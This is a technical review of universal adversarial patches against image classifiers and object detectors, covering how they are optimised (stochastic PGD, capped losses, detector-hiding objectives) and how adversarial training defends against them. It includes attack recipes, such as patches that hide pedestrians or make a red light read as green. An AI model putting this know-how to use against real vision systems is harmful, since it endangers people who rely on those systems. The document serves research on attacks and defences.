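# Universal adversarial patches in training, and how the robustness they give compares with image-specific adversarial training

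## What is a universal adversarial patch, and what is it compared with?

A universal adversarial patch is a small block of pixels that makes an image-recognition model fail on most of the pictures it is pasted into. The attacker optimises the patch once, on a set of sample pictures, and then reuses it unchanged on new ones. A picture with such a patch is a type of adversarial example, which is an input that an attacker has altered so that a model gets it wrong but a person would still get it right.

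The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for a tiny change that would raise its prediction error, and they found one for every sample they tried. Random noise was far less effective. The classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, while much fainter adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to zero. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then introduced a fast method for computing such changes and used the altered images in training, an early form of adversarial training.

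### The patch threat

These early attacks were faint. A patch is in plain view. The attacker overwrites a small region with any pixel values at all and leaves the rest of the picture alone, as Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) did in *Adversarial Patch* with a sticker that made classifiers report a toaster. If $x$ is the image, $\delta$ holds the patch's pixels and the mask $m$ is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 outside it, the altered image is

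$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The region can be quite small. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, used patches covering about 14% of a 64×64 picture for classification, and only 0.45% of a much larger street scene for a traffic-light detector. They put the patch at a random place, so the attacker cannot count on it landing on any particular spot.

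Patches do not quite fit the usual definition of an adversarial example. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) requires that the altered image change the model's label but not a human annotator's, and that it look close to the original to that human. A patch meets the first two conditions but only loosely meets the third. Patches are still the most common form in the survey's table of physical attacks (attacks that someone can carry out with real objects or light), with about 20 of some 65 entries.

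Most work on defences assumes a "white-box" attacker, who knows the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. For universal attacks, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, assume that the attacker knows everything about the model but not the images to which the perturbation will be applied, and must develop it on other images from the same source. This assumption deliberately favours the attacker, since a model that withstands this attacker also withstands one who knows less. For a similar reason, Metzen and colleagues insert their patches directly into the image data, which they treat as a strictly stronger threat than a printed pattern in the scene.

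An attacker would want one patch for all images mostly because the images to be attacked do not exist yet. A camera on a car takes a new picture many times a second, and to attack each one separately the attacker would have to intercept the frame, run an optimisation and put the result back before the model processed it. A universal patch is computed beforehand. Brown and colleagues point out that one person could make a patch offline and share it over the internet for others to print, without knowing the scenes in which it would be used. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, make the same point about faint perturbations, which need no computing power during the attack if they are precomputed. Faint perturbations can also be applied physically, since Mummadi and colleagues note that a semi-transparent sticker on a camera adds the same pattern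 to every picture it takes.

Brown and colleagues observed that their universal patches had to be much larger than the changes needed to cause an error on one known image, where altering a single pixel of a 32×32 picture is often enough. The difference can't be attributed to universality alone, because the patches also had to force a chosen label and, in the hardest setting, work on a model that the attacker had never seen.

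### Four cases, two baselines

An adversarial perturbation can be faint and spread over the whole image or confined to a patch, and either kind can be made for one image or for all images, which gives four cases. A whole-image perturbation may change every pixel, but each by no more than a small bound $\varepsilon$ (8 is a common choice on the usual scale of 0 to 255). In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found single, nearly invisible patterns of this kind that caused errors on most natural images. Patches can also be image-specific, as in *LaVAN* (2018), which fits a patch to one image, one target label and one location. Using about 2% of the pixels and up to 10,000 optimisation steps, this method made the network give the target label in 91% of the configurations tried.

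| | Computed for one image | Computed once for all images |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole-image perturbation** (every pixel, by at most ε) | Goodfellow and colleagues | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues |
| **Patch** (a small region, any pixel values) | *LaVAN* | Brown and colleagues |

"Image-specific adversarial training" can refer to two baselines, which causes a good deal of confusion. "Adversarial training" without further qualification usually means training on whole-image perturbations that the attack computes afresh for each image. In work on patches, it can also mean training on patches computed afresh for each image, as in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020). Metzen and colleagues use both baselines separately. They trained every adversarially trained model in their patch comparison on patches, and trained a separate set of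 models for whole-image perturbations.

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) trained face-recognition models on whole-image perturbations and then attacked them with adversarial patterns inside a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered 6.5% of the pixels. Even the best of these models fell below 40% accuracy against strong versions of the attack, and training had already lowered its accuracy on unaltered faces by about 20 points. On stop signs with adversarial stickers, the best variant stayed below 50%, though the test set had only 40 signs. The same models did far better against the faint perturbations they had trained on, which suggests that the training had worked but had prepared them for a different attack. Models trained on adversarial rectangles instead were highly robust to the physical attacks. A poor result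 for the whole-image baseline against patches is therefore weak evidence of how the patch baseline would perform.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Both baselines share a formula. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write adversarial training as a min-max problem. For a training set of $N$ images it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

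Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x_i$ for the $i$-th image, $y_i$ for its correct label, $\delta_i$ for the change made to the image and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of changes the attacker may make. The loss $L$ grows as the model puts less probability on the correct label, and the sum divided by $N$ is the average over the images. The inner maximisation finds the allowed change to each image that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then finds weights that keep the average of these worst losses low.

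Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which despite its name climbs the loss. For a whole-image perturbation it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random change within the bound, so that no pixel differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign tells, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
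3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Wherever the total change now exceeds $\varepsilon$, cut it back to $\varepsilon$. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

The patch version needs only small changes. Rao and colleagues update only the pixels inside the mask, and their projection just keeps those pixels within the valid brightness range, since a patch has no $\varepsilon$ bound.

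The attack is followed by an ordinary training step on the altered images. It is not obvious that this step lowers the quantity in the formula, because the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the exact inner maximum gives a direction that lowers this quantity. They acknowledge that the theorem's conditions do not hold here, because the network is not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Their case for the method is therefore empirical, based on the steady fall in adversarial loss during training.

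The model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with seven PGD steps and $\varepsilon = 8$ had a clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under a stated attack, depended on the attacker's effort. The same model scored 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty. On handwritten digits, robust accuracy fell from 93.2% to 89.3% when the attack went from 40 steps and one starting point to 100 steps and 20 starting points. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true one, since a stronger attack could lower it.

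### Three risks and their order

In the formula above the attacker answers each image separately. A universal attacker cannot. Mummadi and colleagues capture the difference with three quantities, which they call risks; each is an average loss. Writing $\xi$ for a perturbation and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all images $x$ with their labels $y$, they are:

$$\rho_{exp} = \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

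$$\rho_{adv} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\xi\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\xi, y)\right]$$

$$\rho_{uni} = \max_{\xi\in\mathcal{S}}\, \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x+\xi, y)\right]$$

The expected risk $\rho_{exp}$ is the average loss on clean images. The image-specific adversarial risk $\rho_{adv}$ has the maximum inside the average, so the attacker picks a new perturbation for every image. The universal risk $\rho_{uni}$ has the maximum outside the average, so the attacker picks one perturbation for all images. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, each risk is an error rate, and one minus the risk is the corresponding accuracy.

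For any fixed model, the universal risk cannot exceed the image-specific risk. The proof takes two lines. Let $\xi^*$ be the best universal perturbation. The image-specific attacker could use $\xi^*$ too, so for every single image

$$\max_{\xi\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\xi, y) \;\geq\; L(\theta, x+\xi^*, y)$$

Averaging both sides over all images gives $\rho_{adv}$ on the left and $\rho_{uni}$ on the right, hence $\rho_{adv} \geq \rho_{uni}$.

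This argument doesn't require the perturbation to be faint. For patches, Metzen and colleagues replace $x+\xi$ with the image with patch $\xi$ pasted at a random location, and average over locations as well as images. The argument still holds as long as both attackers choose from the same patches and face the same locations. If the image-specific attacker can also choose among those locations, it can do at least as much damage as before.

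To illustrate the gap, suppose a model correctly classifies three unaltered images, and two patches are available. Patch A causes an error only on image 1, and patch B causes errors only on images 2 and 3.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A everywhere | error | correct | correct | 1 of 3 |
| Patch B everywhere | correct | error | error | 2 of 3 |
| Best patch for each image | error (A) | error (B) | error (B) | 3 of 3 |

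The image-specific attacker uses A on the first image and B on the others, and fools the model on all three. The universal attacker must use the same patch on every image, so it chooses B and fools the model on two. The model's robust accuracy is therefore 0% against the image-specific attacker and 33% against the universal one, so the two figures are not interchangeable. They would be equal only if a single patch were the worst, or tied for the worst, on every image.

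Mummadi and colleagues also state a second inequality, $\rho_{uni} \geq \rho_{exp}$, meaning that a universal attacker does at least as much harm as no attacker. It holds if the set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the zero perturbation, because the attacker can then leave the images alone and get the clean risk. Whole-image perturbations meet this condition, since changing nothing is within any bound $\varepsilon$. A patch that has to overwrite its region does not, because no single block of pixels matches what lies underneath in every picture. For example, a model might mislabel a photograph of a dog because of a ball in one corner. If the patch always lands on the ball, covering it might correct the label whatever the patch contains, and the attack would then have lowered the risk. This example is contrived, and an attacker who searches for the worst patch will normally raise the error rate. The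 second inequality is therefore a reasonable expectation for patches on real models, but unlike the first, it is not a theorem for them.

By the first inequality, $\rho_{uni}$ can never exceed $\rho_{adv}$, so image-specific adversarial training that makes $\rho_{adv}$ small also makes $\rho_{uni}$ small. Rao and colleagues rely on this when they train on image-specific patches. They cite earlier experiments in which such training also improved robustness to universal attacks, and conclude that their method applies to universal patches as well. But the inequality doesn't show that training against universal patches is redundant. It holds for exact maxima, which a training run only approximates with a handful of gradient steps, and it doesn't limit how far apart the two risks can be. Mummadi and colleagues and Metzen and colleagues both knew the inequality and still developed methods for training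 against universal patches.

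## How is a universal patch generated?

Training a model against universal patches requires generating them, and defenders do this the same way attackers do. They start with a measure of the average damage a patch does across many pictures, then change the patch's pixels in small gradient steps until that average stops increasing.

### Averaging over pictures and placements

The usual starting point is the formula behind the toaster sticker of Brown and colleagues. Let $A(\delta, x, l, t)$ stand for the image $x$ after the attacker has transformed the patch $\delta$ by $t$ (a rotation, say, or a change of size) and pasted it in at location $l$. For a chosen target label $\hat{y}$, the attacker looks for the patch

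$$\hat{\delta} = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\; t\sim T,\; l\sim L}\left[\log \Pr\left(\hat{y}\mid A(\delta,x,l,t)\right)\right]$$

$X$ is a set of training images, and the attacker draws transformations from $T$ and locations from $L$ at random. The averages over $t$ and $l$ come from "expectation over transformation", a method that Athalye and colleagues devised to make 3D-printed objects that fool a model from different angles. Brown and colleagues added the average over images, which makes the patch universal. A pattern that works only in front of one background raises the target's probability on few of the sampled images, so it barely raises the average.

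A patch optimised without the average over images is image-specific. Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025) generate *LaVAN* patches this way in *Filtered-ViT* to test a defence. Working on one image at a time, they raise the target label's score and lower the score of the label the model currently ranks highest, stopping once the target's probability passes a threshold. A universal patch has no such natural stopping point, because it fools the model on some images long before others.

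Brown and colleagues tested their patches on five classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They optimised one patch against all five models and others against a single model. For a black-box test, they optimised a patch on four models and tried it on the fifth. At each patch size, they pasted the patch at random places into 400 randomly chosen test images. The optimised patches did far better than the control, an ordinary picture of a toaster, so the effect doesn't come merely from showing the model a toaster.

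They also printed a patch. In a single demonstration, one of the models labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, then "toaster" with 99% confidence once the patch was on the table. The patch had some success against a phone app whose model they had not attacked, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They suggest this may be because they had not restricted the patch to colours that a printer can reproduce. A patch disguised as a tie-dye peace sign kept much of its effectiveness.

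### Stochastic PGD, step by step

Nobody can compute the average in the formula exactly, since it runs over every image, place and transformation. Stochastic PGD estimates it from a small random sample and draws a new sample at each step. Mummadi and colleagues use it because a perturbation has to see many images before it works on new ones, and evaluating all of them at every step would be slow. Metzen and colleagues adapted the method to patches. Their version has no target label and simply raises the loss on the correct one:

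1. Fill the patch with random pixel values between 0 and 1.
2. Draw a batch of images and a random location for each.
3. Paste the patch into every image of the batch and compute the average loss.
4. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to each pixel value of the patch. A given patch pixel lands at a different spot in each image, and its gradient is the average of the gradients at those spots.
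5. Take a sign step of size $\alpha$ and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1, as in ordinary PGD on a patch.
6. Discard the batch and go back to step 2.

For their classifiers, Metzen and colleagues ran 2,500 steps with 64 images per batch while reducing $\alpha$ to a hundredth of its starting value.

This example follows one pixel with a value of 0.95, using batches of only four images, a fixed step size of 0.1 and invented gradients.

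| | Gradients from the four images | Average | Move | Value after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update 1 | +0.6, +0.2, −0.3, +0.1 | +0.15 | 0.95 → 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Update 2 | −0.5, +0.1, −0.2, +0.2 | −0.10 | 1.00 → 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the first update, the average is positive, so the pixel gets brighter until it reaches the limit. An attack on the third image alone would have made it darker. The second batch has different images and patch locations, and the pixel gets darker again. Over thousands of steps, a pixel moves towards values that make the model perform worse on most batches, while effects specific to individual images largely cancel out.

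Using only the gradient's sign helps because the pixel moves by a full step even where the gradient is tiny. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) compared several update rules for whole-image perturbations on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.2% clean accuracy. Plain gradient steps reduced accuracy to 42.6%, and sign steps reduced it to 13.8%. Plain steps with momentum, which carry over part of the previous step, reduced it to 13.1% without using the sign. But they found that rules with normalised gradients, such as the sign, depended less on a well-chosen step size.

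### Why the loss needs a cap

In the first update above, the gradients of three images cancelled exactly, so the fourth image's gradient of +0.6 alone determined the update. With the usual training loss, a single image dominating in this way can ruin the whole attack.

That loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It has no upper limit. As the probability approaches zero the loss keeps growing, although the image has been misclassified for a long time and nothing more is to be gained from it. Mummadi and colleagues describe a "winner-takes-all tendency", in which the perturbation produces extremely confident errors on a few images and leaves the rest correctly classified. The remedy is to cap the loss at some value $\kappa$:

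$$L_{adv} = \min(L, \kappa)$$

Mummadi and colleagues set $\kappa = -\log 0.2 \approx 1.61$, the loss at which the correct label has a probability of 20%. Two imaginary patches, each applied to the same four images, illustrate the effect. Patch A leaves the correct label's probability at 0.9 on three images and lowers it to one in a million on the fourth. Patch B lowers it to 0.1 on all four, and some other label is more probable each time.

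| | Errors | Average loss, no cap | Average loss, capped at 1.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 1 of 4 | 3.53 | 0.48 |
| Patch B | 4 of 4 | 2.30 | 1.61 |

B is clearly the better attack with the cap, although A looks better without it. The cap also sets the gradient to zero for any image whose loss is above $\kappa$, so the next step depends only on the images that the patch has not yet fooled.

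Shafahi and colleagues proposed the same fix at about the same time. On an ImageNet classifier, they found that capping the loss at 9 gave a stronger attack than no cap. Their cap is much looser, since a loss of 9 corresponds to a probability of about 0.0001. In the example above, it would still leave A just ahead, by 2.33 to 2.30. The cap therefore needs to be tuned.

Brown and colleagues' formula avoids the problem differently. It maximises the logarithm of the target's probability, which can't rise above zero, so making an already fooled image even more wrong adds little. Images where the target's probability is still tiny count most.

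### The older search and its cost

The first method for making universal perturbations, introduced by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, works through the training images one by one instead of following an average loss. It starts with a perturbation of zero. If the current perturbation already changes the model's label for an image, the method skips that image. Otherwise, it uses DeepFool, an attack that approximates the model by a linear one, to find the smallest extra change that would push the image over the boundary to another label. It adds that change to the perturbation and cuts the result back to the permitted size. After several passes through the set, it stops when the perturbation changes the labels of a large enough share of the images.

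The search found perturbations, bounded at 10 on the scale of 0 to 255, that changed the labels of 78% to 94% of unseen ImageNet images, depending on the model. But the search is slow, because every image whose label has not yet changed needs its own small optimisation, and an addition made for one image may undo the effect on an earlier one.

Shafahi and colleagues compared this search with their own stochastic gradient attack, which is essentially stochastic PGD with the capped loss. Both methods made ten passes through the same 5,000 training images, with the same bound of 10.

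| | InceptionV1 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy on validation images | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Accuracy under the DeepFool-based perturbation | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy under the stochastic gradient perturbation | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Time for the DeepFool-based search | 9,856 s | 6,076 s |
| Time for the stochastic gradient attack | 482 s | 953 s |

The newer attack was about 20 times faster on InceptionV1 and did more damage. It is faster partly because it processes a whole batch at once on a graphics processor.

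The older search can probably reach a strength similar to the gradient attack's if it has more data and time. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who used 10,000 images and were free to make as many passes as they needed, reported that their perturbation changed 78.9% of labels on GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). That implies an accuracy of at most about 21%, not counting any errors that the perturbation happened to correct. The comparison therefore mainly shows how much the gradient attack achieves with little data and time. This matters a great deal for training, because each change in the model's weights calls for a new perturbation.

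All of these experiments perturbed the whole image. The gradient procedure carries over to patches, with the pasting and clipping described above. The DeepFool-based search suits patches less well, because it looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and patches have no limit on the size of the change.

### How many images does the attacker need?

A universal perturbation can be made from surprisingly few images. On GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used only 500, fewer than one for each ImageNet class, to make a perturbation that changed the labels of more than 30% of validation images. With 10,000 images, the 30% rose to 78.9%. Shafahi and colleagues similarly found that an attack on another Inception model became much stronger once it had more training images than there were classes.

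With 5,000 images, overfitting almost disappeared. The stochastic gradient perturbation for InceptionV1 left 17.2% accuracy on the images used to make it and 19.8% on new ones, and for VGG16 accuracy was no higher on new images. An attacker therefore needs only a modest sample of similar images, not the model's training set. Some recent patches use far fewer images. *TAPDreamer* (2026), an attack on robot controllers, optimises a patch on six images with 500 gradient steps and then reuses it across tasks.

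### Choices that make a patch stronger

Stochastic PGD finds a patch that no small change would make more damaging, but it may not be the most damaging patch possible. The result depends on the method's starting point and the steps it takes. This hardly matters against an undefended model. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and small images, Metzen and colleagues lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 55% to 3% with patches started from random pixels, and other starting points did no better. Against defended models, the starting point can matter much more. One adversarially trained classifier kept 41% accuracy against patches started from random pixels but only 9% against patches started from real images.

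Metzen and colleagues call that second kind of start data initialisation. They crop or shrink an image from the data set to the size of the patch and start the optimisation from it. This works better still if they try many images and choose the one that already does the most damage. Starting from a piece of a real picture probably helps because it contains shapes and textures that the model has learned to recognise, which the optimisation would have to build from nothing if it started from a random patch.

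Metzen and colleagues' low-frequency patches exclude fine detail. Before pasting a patch, they transform it into its spatial frequencies, set everything above a cutoff to zero and transform it back, which leaves only broad, smooth patterns. This sometimes produces stronger attacks, even though in principle it can only weaken them, since it removes most of the possible patches and adds none. They attribute this to a better-behaved optimisation problem, and the result illustrates how far ordinary stochastic PGD can fall short of the true maximum.

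An attacker can also aim at a target class. In stochastic PGD, this means replacing the correct label with the target label and stepping down the gradient instead of up. A target does not make the ideal patch stronger, because causing one particular error is harder than causing any error, but it steers the search into regions it would otherwise miss. Untargeted perturbations tend to produce the same few errors. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that theirs pushed most images towards a handful of dominant labels. Trying several targets gives several different patches. Many of the strongest patches that Metzen and colleagues found resemble the class they evoke, including a ladybug, an orange and the markings of a fire salamander.

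The last of these choices is the step size. Large steps explore widely and small ones refine the patch, but no one knows in advance which size will work best against a given model. For each classifier, Metzen and colleagues tried seven step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.1 with three momentum settings, and used only the lowest accuracy that resulted. Against some adversarially trained models, very few of these combinations greatly reduced accuracy from a random start, so someone who tried only one or two could easily have concluded that the models were robust.

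### Losses for attacking object detectors

An object detector returns a list of boxes instead of a single label. For each candidate box, it computes coordinates, scores for the possible classes and often an "objectness" score, the probability that the box contains any object. It drops boxes with low scores and then removes duplicates that overlap too much. An attacker can interfere with any of these outputs, so the loss depends on which error the attacker wants.

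To hide a person, the attacker has to push every box around that person below the threshold. A widespread loss does this by lowering the highest objectness score. If $o_k$ is the score of candidate box $k$, the attacker minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\left[\max_k\, o_k\left(A(\delta,x,l,t)\right)\right]$$

Once the top box's score has fallen far enough, another box has the highest score, and the next steps work on that one. According to *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), this loss worked best of the three score-based losses tried for an early attack called AdvPatch, and many later attacks adopted it. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) builds on it and applies random rotation, scaling, brightness, contrast and noise to the patch at each step. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against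 Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes a loss that disturbs the boxes' coordinates and the removal of duplicate boxes as well as the scores, on the reasoning that a detector could otherwise make up for the failure of one part with another.

Making a detector report objects that aren't there requires a different loss. The simplest option is to raise the detector's own training loss, which grows with both missed objects and false detections. Metzen and colleagues used this loss against a traffic-light detector. They also tried one variant without the objectness term and another that ignores false detections and so concentrates on hiding real objects. They ran each setting for 4,000 steps and observed that the patches converged fairly early.

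Patches optimised against a detector itself can change what it detects elsewhere in the picture, whereas Brown and colleagues had expected that a toaster patch would just be detected as a toaster. Metzen and colleagues kept their patches clear of every real traffic light, but the share of real lights that the undefended detector found still fell from 47% to 37%. Its mean average precision (mAP), which false detections also lower, fell from 0.41 to 0.09, so false detections probably caused much of that drop. Low-frequency patches were the most effective at causing false detections in most of the defended detectors, but were useless for hiding lights from any of them.

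A patch can also change only the label of a detected box. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) places a patch directly below a traffic light and optimises it so that the detector still finds the light but labels it green instead of red. The loss includes a penalty on green pixels in the patch, because otherwise the detector might report the patch as a second light.

### Two attacks from 2026

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, applied one recipe to six object detectors and five vision-language models, which take a text prompt such as "person" and return a box. They optimised one patch per model on 1,324 photographs of single people, pasting it over the middle of the body with a side half as long as the shorter side of the person's box. The patch varied at random by up to 20° in rotation and 10% in brightness. Their loss has three parts:

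$$L = L_s + 0.01\,L_{nps} + 0.01\,L_{tv}$$

The term $L_s$ measures how strongly the model detects the person. For an ordinary detector, it is the highest person score, and for a vision-language model, it is the log-probability of the first token of the box's description. $L_{nps}$ penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and $L_{tv}$ penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which a camera would blur.

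Because a patch over someone's chest might hide them simply by being in the way, Liang and colleagues counted only images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square of the same size. The attack success rate ranged from 18% to 78% for the detectors and from 9% to 58% for the vision-language models. The patches also varied in how universal they were. On street scenes from a different data set, the success rate rose from 78% to 86% against one detector but fell from 55% to 15% against one of the vision-language models. Liang and colleagues pasted all of the patches in digitally, so these figures don't directly measure how well printed patches work.

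The other attack is meant for detectors that the attacker can't inspect. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimise one patch against two detectors at once, as Brown and colleagues did with five classifiers, and adjust each detector's weight during the run. Their loss multiplies the average object confidence by a classification term and adds a smoothness penalty. On a standard set of everyday photographs, a third detector that wasn't used in the optimisation had an mAP of 32% with the patch and 57% with a plain grey one.

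The older AdvPatch left that detector at 37%, but Zhu and colleagues had optimised it on a single detector, so the newer method's somewhat better result may come largely from using two. Their own tests partly support this, since removing the adaptive weighting raised mAP by less than half a percentage point on each of the three detectors. Removing the smoothness penalty made a larger difference, raising mAP on one of them from 29% to 38%, even though the penalty is usually meant to help a patch survive printing and these tests were digital.

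## Why is a fixed stock of patches not enough for training?

Stochastic PGD searches for a patch while the model's weights stay fixed, but training changes the weights at every step. The patch that did the most damage before a step may do less after it, and another patch may do more. Let $\delta^*(\theta)$ be the most harmful universal patch for a model with weights $\theta$:

$$\delta^*(\theta) = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y,l}\left[L\left(\theta, A(\delta,x,l), y\right)\right]$$

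A defender who computes the patch $\delta^*(\theta_0)$ once and trains on it lowers the loss for that patch. But training changes the weights to $\theta_1$, and an attacker who knows them will use $\delta^*(\theta_1)$, which the model was not trained on.

A toy model with a two-pixel patch shows how this can happen. Each pixel has a value between −1 and 1, and adds that value times a weight to the score of the correct label. The most harmful patch gives each pixel the opposite sign to its weight. Training on this patch raises the score by moving each weight towards the sign of its pixel. Suppose both weights move by 0.9.

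| | Weights | Effect of patch (−1, +1) | Effect of patch (+1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | +0.5, −0.8 | −1.3 | +1.3 |
| After training on (−1, +1) | −0.4, +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The patch used in training now raises the correct label's score, so the model has learned to use it as a cue for that label. Its mirror image was harmless before training and is now the most harmful patch. Training shrank the worst possible effect from −1.3 to −0.5, but someone who tested only the old patch would conclude that the problem was gone.

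A defender could compute a new patch after every weight update, as image-specific adversarial training does for each image, but a universal patch needs far more than the seven PGD steps that Mądry and colleagues used. With the 2,500 steps that Metzen and colleagues used to attack their classifiers, every weight update would need 2,500 extra gradient computations. Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018) rejected this approach as infeasible in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, and Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022) reached the same conclusion about patches in their survey, *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*. Their judgement is fair if the defender optimises every patch from scratch until it stops improving.

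### Precomputed sets and generators

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a fixed pool of ten universal whole-image perturbations and trained the network for five more epochs (passes through the training set) on data that included them. They then computed a new perturbation against the retrained network. It changed the network's label on 76.2% of validation images, compared with 93.7% when the original network was attacked the same way.

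They then repeated the procedure, computing ten new perturbations for the retrained network. The new attack changed 80.0% of labels, slightly more than after the first round, and further repetitions brought no improvement.

Ten perturbations may have been too few. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, could make as many as they liked. They trained a generator, a second neural network that turns 100 random numbers into a whole-image perturbation, while keeping the classifier's weights fixed. The generator's loss compares the probability of the classifier's original label with that of the most probable other label. As with the capped loss, an image stops influencing the generator's training once the perturbation fools the classifier on that image.

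Giving the generator different random numbers produces different perturbations, and this variety did not weaken the attack. Against a VGG-19 classifier for CIFAR-10, the perturbations caused errors on 66.6% of images, compared with 66.1% for a generator that always received the same numbers.

Hayes and Danezis then alternated between attack and defence for 20 rounds, each time training a generator against the current classifier and retraining the classifier on the generator's perturbations. In every round, the retrained classifier got nearly all images with known perturbations right, but a new generator could always find perturbations that worked against it. The success of new attacks fell by only 25% between the first and last rounds and then levelled off. They argue that if the training were a real defence, errors under new attacks should have tended towards zero.

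A shortage of examples is therefore unlikely to be the main problem, although perturbations from one generator share much of their structure, so they are less varied than one would expect from their number. They were also all made for the same frozen classifier, and retraining replaced that classifier with a different one.

### A set that grows with the model

Pérolat and colleagues kept the old perturbations and added new ones as training went on. Their method adapts "fictitious play", an algorithm from game theory in which each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. Here one player chooses a classifier and the other a universal perturbation or patch. The procedure has three steps:

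1. Train the classifier for several thousand steps on the original images and on copies with each stored perturbation.
2. Compute a new universal perturbation against the current classifier.
3. Add it to the store and go back to step 1.

Storing perturbations takes little space, since each is no larger than a single image. Full fictitious play would also require storing every past classifier and choosing one at random for each prediction. Pérolat and colleagues avoid this by training a single classifier on an average of the losses from all rounds so far.

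This averaging gives the newest perturbation the least weight, even though it best fits the classifier's current parameters. The original images appear in the loss of every round, but a new perturbation appears only in the latest. By the third round, the original images have about 71% of the total weight, the first perturbation 21% and the second 8%. In the patch experiments, the classifier was also updated 5,000 times before each new patch, which took 10,000 gradient steps to compute.

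They measured accuracy under the newest perturbation before it entered training, so a classifier could not score well just by memorising the ones it had trained on. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy under whole-image perturbations with a bound of 8 almost matched clean accuracy. They also trained against round patches whose diameter was 40% of the image's width on CIFAR-100 and 50% on ImageNet. These classifiers were clearly more robust than ordinarily trained ones on both data sets, and they lost only a little clean accuracy on CIFAR-100.

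These results are much better than those from the precomputed sets, but the test was fairly mild, with only one new perturbation per round. For patches, the only comparison was with ordinary training. Mummadi and colleagues later tested early defences against faint universal perturbations head to head.

### Training a patch generator alongside the classifier

In their survey, Sharma and colleagues call *Vax-a-Net* (Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, 2020) the first training-time defence against patches, although Pérolat and colleagues had trained against patches two years earlier. Vax-a-Net also uses a generator, but updates it throughout the classifier's training. The generator produces a patch from random numbers and a target class in less than a second, whereas the usual optimisation takes minutes.

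Training begins with the classifier frozen. For 500 epochs, only the generator learns, until its patches cause the target label on about 80% of training images. From then on, the two networks take turns with every batch. The method rotates each patch by up to 45°, scales it to between 1% and 25% of the image and pastes it at a random place. The classifier's loss is

$$L_f = \mathbb{E}\left[J(f(\tilde{x}), y) + J(f(x), y) + 2\,J(f(w), c)\right]$$

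where $J$ is cross-entropy, $f$ the classifier, $\tilde{x}$ the image with the patch, $x$ the clean image and $y$ its correct label. The last term concerns $w$, a real image of the class $c$ that the patch imitates. Without it, the classifier could resist a toaster patch by never reporting toasters at all.

Unlike a fixed stock, Vax-a-Net's patches change as the classifier changes. Gittings and colleagues observed this by also testing the generator's current patches on the original, undefended classifier during training. The success rate was erratic but fell over time, so the patches that fooled the new weights were becoming less effective against the old ones.

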